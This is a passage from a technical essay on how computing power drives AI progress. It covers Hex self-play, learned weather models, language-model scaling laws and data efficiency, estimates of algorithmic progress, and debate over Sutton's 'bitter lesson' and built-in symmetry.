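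A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the games. If each player instead drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won, the player with twice as many draws would also win two-thirds of the time. Jones suggests that training may work like collecting strategies, where the player that has found the better one wins, but he says the similarity may be a coincidence. The random-number contest would give 400 rating points per tenfold increase in compute, somewhat less than he measured.

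On the 9-by-9 board, a tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search during play, until the program was examining only one position per move. Searching longer takes less compute overall if the network will play only a handful of games, but training more and searching less takes less if it will play millions. Jones had thought compute was much easier to provide during play than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to prepare for every position that might arise. The same choice later became important for language models, which can use more or less computation on each answer.

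Hex is a small game with simple rules, so the exact figures may not carry over to other games. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work in which Neumann and Gros found similarly regular gains in Connect Four and Pentago, from both more compute and larger networks.

### Weather forecasting

Weather models are hand-written programs that improve with computing power in another way. They divide the atmosphere into a grid of boxes and use the laws of physics to calculate how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box will change over the next few minutes. They repeat the calculation until they reach the day being forecast. A faster computer can use smaller boxes. Halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many boxes and the time steps must be half as long. A thousand times the computing power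 therefore allows boxes a tenth as wide.

The first computer weather forecasts, run in 1950 on the American machine ENIAC, each took about 24 hours to predict 24 hours of weather. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) estimates that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so that a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Satellites, better physics, better ways of estimating the current weather and faster computers all contributed.

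More computing power helps hand-written weather models because people know the equations, much as they know the rules of chess. They know less about anything smaller than a grid box, such as a single cloud, so modellers have to approximate its effects with formulas they design and tune.

A learned weather model replaces the equations with a network that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from recent ones. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours earlier. It then uses its prediction as input for the next step, and 40 such steps make a ten-day forecast. GraphCast beat the leading physics model of the time, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. It produced a forecast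 in under a minute on one specialised chip, while the physics model needed a supercomputer.

The European centre put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025. The centre reported that AIFS outperformed physics models by up to 20% on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. It runs AIFS alongside its physics model, which has a much finer grid and predicts more quantities.

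Hurricanes are a demanding test because they are rare and forecasting mistakes can be deadly. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Physics models have usually taken about a decade to improve that much. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (meteorologist Michael Lowry, September 2026) compares DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts, which human experts prepare using many models. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, DeepMind's model predicted storms' paths more accurately than the official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

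These results depend on physics models in two ways. GraphCast learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European centre made by combining observations with a physics model, which fills in the gaps between measurements. The learned models in daily use also generally start from an estimate of the current weather that a physics model helped to produce. Aardvark Weather, a research system from 2025, forecasts directly from observations, but its training still used ERA5. The small amount of computing power needed to run a learned model therefore doesn't include decades of earlier work and computation.

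Physics models also remain better at forecasting some events outside the range of the training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested GraphCast and two other learned models on record heat, cold and wind. The European centre's physics model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. The learned models tended to predict temperatures closer to those in their training data, and their errors were larger when the weather broke a record by a wider margin.

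Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the same weakness directly in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed all category 3 to 5 cyclones from a learned model's training data, then tested it on category 5 storms. It consistently predicted weaker storms. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean region, the model could still forecast some of them there because it had learned from similar storms in other regions. A physics model does not need examples of such strong storms, because the same equations apply to weak and strong storms.

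## 2017 to 2026: scaling laws and how much a given amount of compute buys

In Jones's Hex experiments, the gain from extra compute was regular enough to predict. Researchers had already found the same regularity in language models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data or the compute. Developers fit the formula to many small training runs and use it to plan a large one, because large runs are too expensive for trial and error.

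In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu trained networks on growing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, speech recognition and image recognition. The error fell as a power law, so each tenfold increase in data cut it by the same proportion. Better network designs reduced the error at every data size but hardly changed that proportion. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models also followed power laws in the number of parameters and in compute. They advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as many tokens.

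Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about as much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier error to Kaplan's team using small models, leaving out the parameters that represent individual tokens (a large share of a small model), and beginning every run with a warm-up period of the same length. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed Hoffmann's advice.

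### A formula for the loss

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this loss with

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss. Most sentences could continue in several ways, so even a perfect model could not predict every token. The second term is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. Together they make up the reducible loss, which is all that training can remove.

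The constants that Hoffmann's team published did not fit the team's own results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had made the published constants worse. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the team had used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected constants, which agree with 20, are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

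For a model with Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size penalty is 0.081, the data penalty is 0.075, and the total loss is 1.97.

### Dividing a fixed amount of compute

Training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, so with *C* fixed, a developer who makes the model 1% larger must train it on about 1% less text. The larger model lowers the size penalty by α percent, and the smaller amount of text raises the data penalty by β percent. At the best split these two changes cancel:

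$$\alpha \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Substituting *D* = *C*/6*N* and solving for *N* gives

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

Putting these back into the formula makes both penalties shrink at the same rate, so the reducible loss is also a power law in compute:

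$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

With the corrected constants, the exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or about 0.178. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about a third, since 10<sup>−0.178</sup> is about 0.66. The best use of that compute is a model 3.3 times as large, trained on 3.1 times as much text.

| Compute (operations) | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
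|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.8 billion | 60 billion | 0.49 | 2.31 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 9.0 billion | 184 billion | 0.32 | 2.14 |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 29 billion | 566 billion | 0.21 | 2.03 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 0.14 | 1.96 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, so the absolute gains shrink, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. The lower rows are extrapolations, because the largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. With the original constants, the reduction would be 30% per tenfold increase instead of 34%, so the result doesn't depend much on the correction.

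Companies usually train smaller models on far more text than this split recommends. The formula counts only training compute, but a company also pays to run the model each time someone uses it, and a smaller model needs less compute per answer. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers who want a small model may use 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio.

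### Lower loss is not a particular ability

A scaling law predicts how well a model will predict text on average, but not whether the model can add large numbers or find a bug. The average covers every token, including the many commas and common words unrelated to any given skill.

Two models with nearly equal losses can therefore differ a lot on a test. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed a training method and lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by only 3%. The new model scored 10.2 percentage points higher on a set of yes-or-no reading questions and 2.2 points higher on science questions. It did better on six of eight test measures, but not on the other two. Across many models, loss and test scores do tend to improve together, and Kim and colleagues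 found that their models with lower loss also scored higher on standard tests.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

An older theory is based on the geometry of the data. An image of a digit has 784 pixels, but real digits vary in far fewer independent ways, such as slant and thickness, so they lie close to a surface with a small number of dimensions, *d*. A network does best on cases close to its training examples. Halving the distance between neighbouring examples takes 4 times as many examples on a two-dimensional surface and 1,024 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. With *D* examples, the distance shrinks as *D*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, and if the error depends on a power of the distance, the error is also a power law in *D*. More parameters help in the same way, by letting the network divide the surface into smaller pieces.

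In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan predicted an exponent of about 4/*d* for model size and confirmed it on artificial tasks where they could choose *d*. For language, the fitted exponent of 0.35 would imply about 11 dimensions, which seems very few for everything people write about.

Another theory treats prediction as a large collection of separate skills, some needed constantly and others hardly ever. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns them in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill matters for a share of tokens proportional to *k*<sup>−(1+*a*)</sup>. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still loses on all the others:

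$$L - E \;\propto\; \sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+a)} \;\approx\; \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, *N*, the loss falls as *N*<sup>−*a*</sup>. The theory also explains how abrupt changes could produce a smooth curve, since the average over thousands of skills changes steadily even if the model learns each one suddenly. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) reports that mathematicians have proved that this account holds for several artificial tasks.

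The simplest version fits real language models less well. If a model must see a certain number of examples of a skill to learn it, then *D* tokens are enough for about *D*<sup>1/(1+*a*)</sup> skills, and the data exponent should be *a*/(1+*a*). A size exponent of 0.348 then implies a data exponent of 0.26, but the corrected Chinchilla fit gives 0.37. The data may not need to contain power laws for the loss to follow one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the loss of models trained on random walks through networks of points followed a power law, although the data contained no obvious one.

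Cagnetta and colleagues went further and predicted the data exponent from measurements of the text. They used two facts about language. Tokens that are far apart tell less about each other, so the statistical link between tokens *n* places apart weakens as *n*<sup>−*r*</sup>. Longer context also makes the next token easier to predict, and the uncertainty that a model could still remove by looking back more than *n* tokens falls as *n*<sup>−*q*</sup>. In a sample of *D* tokens, chance produces apparent links of strength about *D*<sup>−1/2</sup>, which hide any weaker real ones. The model can therefore learn only from tokens up to a distance *n*\* away, where

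$$(n^*)^{-r} \approx D^{-1/2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^* \propto D^{\frac{1}{2r}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L - E \;\propto\; D^{-\frac{q}{2r}}$$

On this theory, extra text helps mainly by letting the model use more distant context. The team tested it on a collection of simple children's stories and on Wikipedia articles:

| Text | *q* | *r* | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's stories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 |
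| Wikipedia articles | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 |

As the training samples grew, the models' loss fell at close to the predicted rates, although nobody had fitted the theory to those curves. The theory is therefore the best-tested explanation so far, but only within a narrow range. The models could use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas commercial models handle more than 100,000. The team also had to estimate *q* with trained models, because counting every long sequence of words is impossible, though different kinds of network gave consistent values.

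Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from how the networks work and are nearly the same for any text. The last step in a language model turns scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As the probabilities approach the right answer, the gradient shrinks, and Liu and Gore calculate that the loss then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. They also derive an exponent of one-third for model size. Together these give an exponent of one-sixth for compute, so ten times the compute removes 32% of the reducible loss, almost the same as in the corrected Chinchilla fit.

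Liu and Gore found that their exponents agreed well with data from three families of language models. But they fitted the other constants to the same data, and formulas with free exponents also fit well, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. Cagnetta and colleagues expect training on different text to change the exponent, while Liu and Gore expect it to change only the constants in front. The experiments on the stories and the Wikipedia articles favour Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction, but they limited the amount of data, and Liu and Gore's theory concerns models that see fresh text throughout training.

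### How much data models need compared with people

The formula counts every token equally, although models learn much more from some text than from other text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI has improved mainly because developers gave it more and better data, and that models have made little progress in learning from less. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. A teenager also learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the driving data used to train self-driving cars.

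Patel rejects the reply that evolution did most of the training for us, arguing that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store the equivalent of a large model's parameters, so people must learn most of what they know during their lives. Another reply is that people also learn from sight and sound, but people who have been blind or deaf since birth grow up with the same general intelligence.

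Human brains might also learn from less data because they are larger, with about 100 trillion connections against Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters for a leading model. The scaling law limits how far this can go, since extra parameters reduce only the size penalty. Suppose a model starts at the best split, and its developers want the same loss from as little text as possible. Even with infinitely many parameters they would need

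$$\frac{D'}{D} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{-1/\beta}$$

of the original text, which is about a seventh with the corrected constants. (Patel gives a factor of about 10.) Neither figure comes close to 50,000. The calculation stretches the formula beyond the conditions in which Hoffmann's team fitted it, however. Xu and colleagues found that the formula fails when data is scarce, because the harm from having less text grows with the size of the model instead of staying constant.

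Patel also grants that inefficient learning can still be worthwhile. A person who needed to read every public program to become a competent programmer would never finish, but a company can train a model that way once and use it billions of times.

Patel and a co-author compared better data with better learning methods by training small models with every combination of seven public training recipes and seven text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports that, with the oldest recipe, switching from the oldest text to the newest cut the compute needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12. With the oldest text, switching from the oldest recipe to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, upgrading both would cut compute by a factor of 44, but the yearly rate they report implies a factor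 of only about 15, so the gains overlap. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, and careful selection of text probably matters most for models that small, since they have little capacity to waste.

### Using compute to make up for missing text

Better data often comes from more computation. A trained classifier produced the best collection in Patel's experiment by selecting, from a huge scrape of the web, the pages it predicted would improve a model. Developers also have models attempt problems many times and train them on the attempts that an automatic checker accepts, much as AlphaZero learned from its own games.

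This matters because, according to estimates cited by Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used to train language models grows fourfold. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: too few examples of a familiar kind, examples that are not good enough, and no examples of some skill. It argues that models can, by thinking for longer, produce better examples than people do, but that this becomes harder once there are no human experts left to copy.

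Reading the same text again is the simplest option. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fade quickly. Eventually the model starts to memorise, and its loss on new text rises. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend the Chinchilla formula to cover this:

$$L = E + (L_0 - E)\frac{h}{1+h}$$

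Here *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and *h* is the sum of three penalties. The penalty for having too few parameters is *a*/*N*<sup>α</sup>. The penalty for too little training is *b*/*T*<sup>β</sup>, where *T* counts all the tokens processed, including repeats. The penalty for memorising is *cN*<sup>γ</sup>/*D*<sup>δ</sup>, where *D* excludes repeats, so this penalty grows with the size of the model and shrinks as the amount of different text increases. When text is plentiful, the formula reduces to Chinchilla's. In 16 of 18 tests it predicted the results of larger training runs better than five rival formulas did. It implies that for any fixed collection of text, enlarging a model beyond a certain size makes it worse.

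That point depends on the training method. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, and with standard settings a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, to as much as 30 times its usual level, the loss kept falling as the models grew. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models, as AlexNet's developers had done, lowered the loss further. Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one, but a single small model trained to imitate the eight kept 83% of the benefit.

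*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) obtained a large set of models with less compute by saving a copy at the end of each short cycle of training. Each new copy was trained partly to match the predictions of the one before. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) measured how extra compute affects loss when the training data is fixed at 100 million tokens. Under an earlier method, the loss reached its minimum of 3.35 at about 10<sup>19</sup> operations and rose with further compute. With settings adjusted to the size of each run and several models averaged, the loss was 3.27 with the same compute and below 3.20 with ten times as much.

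Other teams have a model write additional text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a model rephrases real documents many times, and the new versions are added to the training data alongside the originals. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports larger gains, equivalent to having 3.4 to 8.6 times as much text, from a method that also favours material the model has not yet learned. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues first trained models on artificial sequences that are not language, which saved at least 21 billion tokens of ordinary training for a model with 3 billion parameters.

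| Method | Real text available | Equivalent increase in real text |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding random tokens in the input (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million tokens | 1.3 times |
| Rephrased documents (*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*) | 200 million tokens | 1.5 to 1.8 times |
| Stronger weight decay and averaging (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million tokens | 5.2 times |
| Generated text (*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*) | 800 million tokens | 5.2 times |
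| Many linked copies (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million tokens | 12.9 times |

The teams used different starting points, so the table does not rank the methods. The rephrasing result also comes partly from other text, which the model that wrote the new versions had learned from. Still, all these methods use computation to get more out of the same real text.

The amounts of text in these experiments are close to what a person takes in by adulthood, so models and people can be roughly compared. The best system of Mandal and colleagues made a total of 960 passes through its 100 million tokens and then answered 49% of a set of easy school science questions correctly. Guessing would give about 25%, since most of the questions have four choices. A factor of 13 is valuable to a company that is short of text, but most of the gap between models and people remains.

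### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Researchers measure improvements in algorithms by how much compute they save, so a method that reaches the same loss with half the compute counts as a twofold gain. For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues collected results from 230 language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's team estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

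To find out which inventions had produced that gain, Gundlach and colleagues replaced components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9. Including other researchers' estimates for changes the team could not test, such as better training text, brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

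Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. Before 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all the tokens of a training passage at once. When they trained both kinds at several sizes, the transformer's loss fell more steeply with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the two curves continue in the same way, switching to the transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350 at the scale of large models in 2023. Replacing Kaplan's split between parameters and text with Hoffmann's reduced it by another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could explain, which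 was a factor of about 3,400 in total.

The conclusion rests on small experiments. The biggest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The estimate for 2023 extrapolates those curves by a factor of about 100,000. LSTMs might also have done better if researchers had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have on transformers.

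Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely, partly because they measure different things:

| Source | Basis of the estimate | Compute saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Test scores of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extended to large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Published results of many models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
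| Epoch AI | Author's judgement, covering all stages of training | 10 times (range 2 to 50) |

The first and last rows count better data as well as better algorithms. Estimates may also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that all imply that cost halves every six to eight months, and argues that two of them concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one.

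If Gundlach and colleagues are right, researchers can easily overlook a good idea, because a method that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. An organisation with little compute also gains less from the same invention. Patel and his co-author reach a related conclusion about the modest factor of 3.7 they measured for training recipes. Very large training runs tend to break down or run out of memory, and much of the research on model design went into preventing this. They think this research mainly made it possible to use more compute, a benefit that experiments on small models cannot detect.

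## 2019 to 2026: Sutton's "bitter lesson" and the case for built-in knowledge

By 2019, methods that used more computation had overtaken written knowledge in speech recognition, image recognition, chess and Go. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training on a score for the system's own attempts), thought that AI researchers kept failing to learn from this history. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short blog post, made an argument that runs roughly as follows:

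1. Compute gets exponentially cheaper, so soon after a typical research project ends, researchers have vastly more of it.
2. Building human knowledge of a task into a program always helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the knowledge even gets in the way.
3. Search and learning seem to keep improving however much compute they get.
4. The contents of minds, such as our ways of thinking about space and objects, are too complex for anyone to write down.

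Researchers should therefore build in only general methods for discovering knowledge, and leave the discovering to the program.

The first three premises generalise from history, and the fourth is a reason to expect the pattern to continue. The lesson is partly about how researchers behave. Sutton grants that knowledge and computation don't have to conflict, but he argues that in practice they compete for researchers' time, that people become attached to one approach, and that built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

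### General methods in hand-written programs

Sutton's distinction between general methods and built-in knowledge differs from the distinction between learned and hand-written programs. People wrote Deep Blue's search by hand, yet Sutton counts its victory as a success for general methods, because looking ahead works in many games. Samuel's checkers program learned its weights, but only for features that people had listed.

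Many programs combine the two approaches Sutton contrasts, built-in human knowledge and general methods that rely on computing power. Michael Nielsen points out in his notes on Sutton's essay that Deep Blue judged positions by about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook half the usual credit for an open file if the pawn blocking the file could capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers considered this feature critical in the second game against Kasparov.

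Nielsen mainly complains that the lesson predicts too little. Sutton says that general methods are "ultimately" the most effective, which could mean in five years or in a hundred. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a system like AlphaZero in 1997. He is almost certainly right, since AlphaZero needed 5,000 specialised chips just to generate its training games.

Nielsen also objects to Sutton's choice of examples. Nobody trains a network to be a pocket calculator, and in factoring large numbers, algorithms people devised have contributed far more than faster hardware. Nielsen thinks that replying that these tasks aren't AI just excludes the counterexamples by definition. The fourth premise suggests a better reply, which is that the lesson should apply only to tasks whose rules nobody can state, and people can write down all the rules a calculator needs. This version of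 the lesson is narrower than Sutton's wording but fits the history better.

### Where the human work goes

A week after Sutton's post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning moves human effort elsewhere instead of removing it. People designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and Brooks thought that learning this ability from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the training method and the data. When a network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign, Brooks blamed its lack of colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's real colour in different light. He thought that teaching colour constancy with a huge set of labelled images would build in just as much knowledge as programming it.

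Sutton partly concedes the point about convolution in his essay, where he says that modern vision networks still use it. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that researchers do need sophisticated algorithms, but ones that scale with computation instead of human input. This answers much of Brooks's objection. Inventing the convolutional layer took ingenuity, but people only had to do it once and could then use the design in networks of every size, whereas they had to change XCON's rules constantly. The answer is weaker for data, which people have to keep writing, selecting and labelling.

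Brooks also objected to how much computing and electricity learned systems need. Chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain. He wrongly expected every new problem to need its own specialised chip. The transformer works for text, images and molecules, and the same chips can run all of them. But cheaper computing explains only part of the growth in training compute, which has been about fourfold a year. Even at the faster of Cireşan and colleagues' two rates, the same money buys only twice as much computing each year. Most of the remaining twofold growth has to come from bigger budgets, which cannot keep growing at that rate forever.

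Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam posted a reply in April 2019, as den Hengst (2019) notes. Welling argued that data can replace human knowledge only where there is enough of it, and that models based on human understanding matter where data is scarce. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer as saying that some problems in particle physics are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable with built-in symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

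A defender of Sutton can answer that data shortages are often temporary and that simulators can supply more data. But simulators contain hand-written physics, and some shortages last. For example, learned weather models underestimated category 5 storms when their training data contained no strong storms.

### Convolution and attention

Image recognition allows a direct test, because researchers can train the same networks on different amounts of data. A convolutional layer assumes that nearby pixels are related, while a vision transformer assumes much less. The transformer cuts the picture into patches and applies attention, which lets every patch draw on every other, with learned weights determining how much. In *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, Walton (2025) gives QR codes as a case where the convolutional assumption fails, since neighbouring pixels do little to predict each other.

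In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google compared vision transformers with convolutional networks. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, the transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With 14 million images the two were roughly level, and with 300 million the transformers did better. The best transformer classified 88.6% of ImageNet's test images correctly, against 87.5% for a leading convolutional network, and took about a quarter of the processor time to train.

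Convolution did not level off, so this only looks like a case of Sutton's second premise. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images, with compute budgets similar to those of the best vision transformers. The networks performed about as well as the transformers, and the best one reached 90.4%. The assumption about nearby pixels therefore helps a lot when data is scarce but seems to make little difference when data is abundant. Walton and colleagues used that assumption to make vision transformers that can learn from small collections, by putting a small convolutional stage before the attention layers.

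### Built-in symmetry at large scale

The assumption about nearby pixels is only roughly true, but some symmetries in physics are exact. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it and otherwise stay the same. A network *f* is equivariant if its design guarantees this:

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every rotation *g* and every input *x*. An ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from examples, usually with the help of rotated copies.

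Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether the guarantee still helps when data and compute are plentiful. They simulated 400,000 scenes of rigid objects falling and colliding, and trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict where the objects would go next. The best loss for *C* operations was

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

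From 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> operations, the equivariant network had about half the loss of the ordinary one. The ordinary network would need roughly 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. It may never catch up, because the formulas' two exponents are equal within the margin of error. Taken literally, the formulas imply that it would catch up at about 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

The saving is smaller in practice because the equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently. Training times for the same number of operations differed by as much as a factor of ten. When the team limited the amount of data instead, the equivariant network did much better at first, but the ordinary one matched it after thousands of passes through randomly transformed copies of the data. Both networks also had other knowledge built in, such as a rule that each object must move as one rigid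 piece, which improved the results substantially.

*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reports an advantage that grows with scale. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms.

| Network | How it handles rotation | Compute exponent | Loss removed by 10 times the compute |
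|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Learns it from data | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built-in arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation doesn't change | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed directional patterns that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

These networks differ in other ways too, so symmetry may not account for the whole gap. But eSEN's own exponent improved when it could represent finer directional patterns, and the networks' ranking stayed the same when computing was measured in hours of training instead of operations. Penalising an ordinary network for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent. The experiments were small, since every model had to fit on one graphics processor, and they left out ordinary transformers, which became unstable as they grew.

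Many developers have nevertheless moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules, does not use it, and *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes relaxing or dropping it as a re-emerging pattern. *Zatom-1* (2026) reports that the field came to regard equivariant networks as slower and generally inferior. It challenges that view with an equivariant version of its own molecular model, which learned faster and scored higher.

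One reason to drop built-in symmetry is to save time and memory. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (2026) describes PET, a network that learns rotational symmetry from data. At the same numerical precision, PET fits 2 to 14 times as many atoms on a graphics processor as equivariant networks, which have the symmetry built in. Enlarging PET made it both more accurate and more nearly symmetric. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) recommend adding only the minimum necessary structure to unconstrained networks, which they found made them more stable and more accurate.

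Sutton lists symmetries among the things researchers should stop building into their systems. For exact physical symmetries, the evidence so far is mostly against him. Models can learn these symmetries from data. Some equivariant designs need extra time and memory, but none of these experiments found that building symmetries in otherwise becomes a handicap as compute grows.

### Structure that helps and structure that limits

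Built-in structure can affect each part of a scaling law:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{F}{C^{\gamma}}$$

Built-in structure that is true of the problem can lower *F*, as in Brehmer and colleagues' experiment, or raise γ, as in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's. If the structure is false, it raises *E*, the irreducible loss. Samuel's polynomial, for example, could not represent how features combine, and it levelled off well before his signature tables did.

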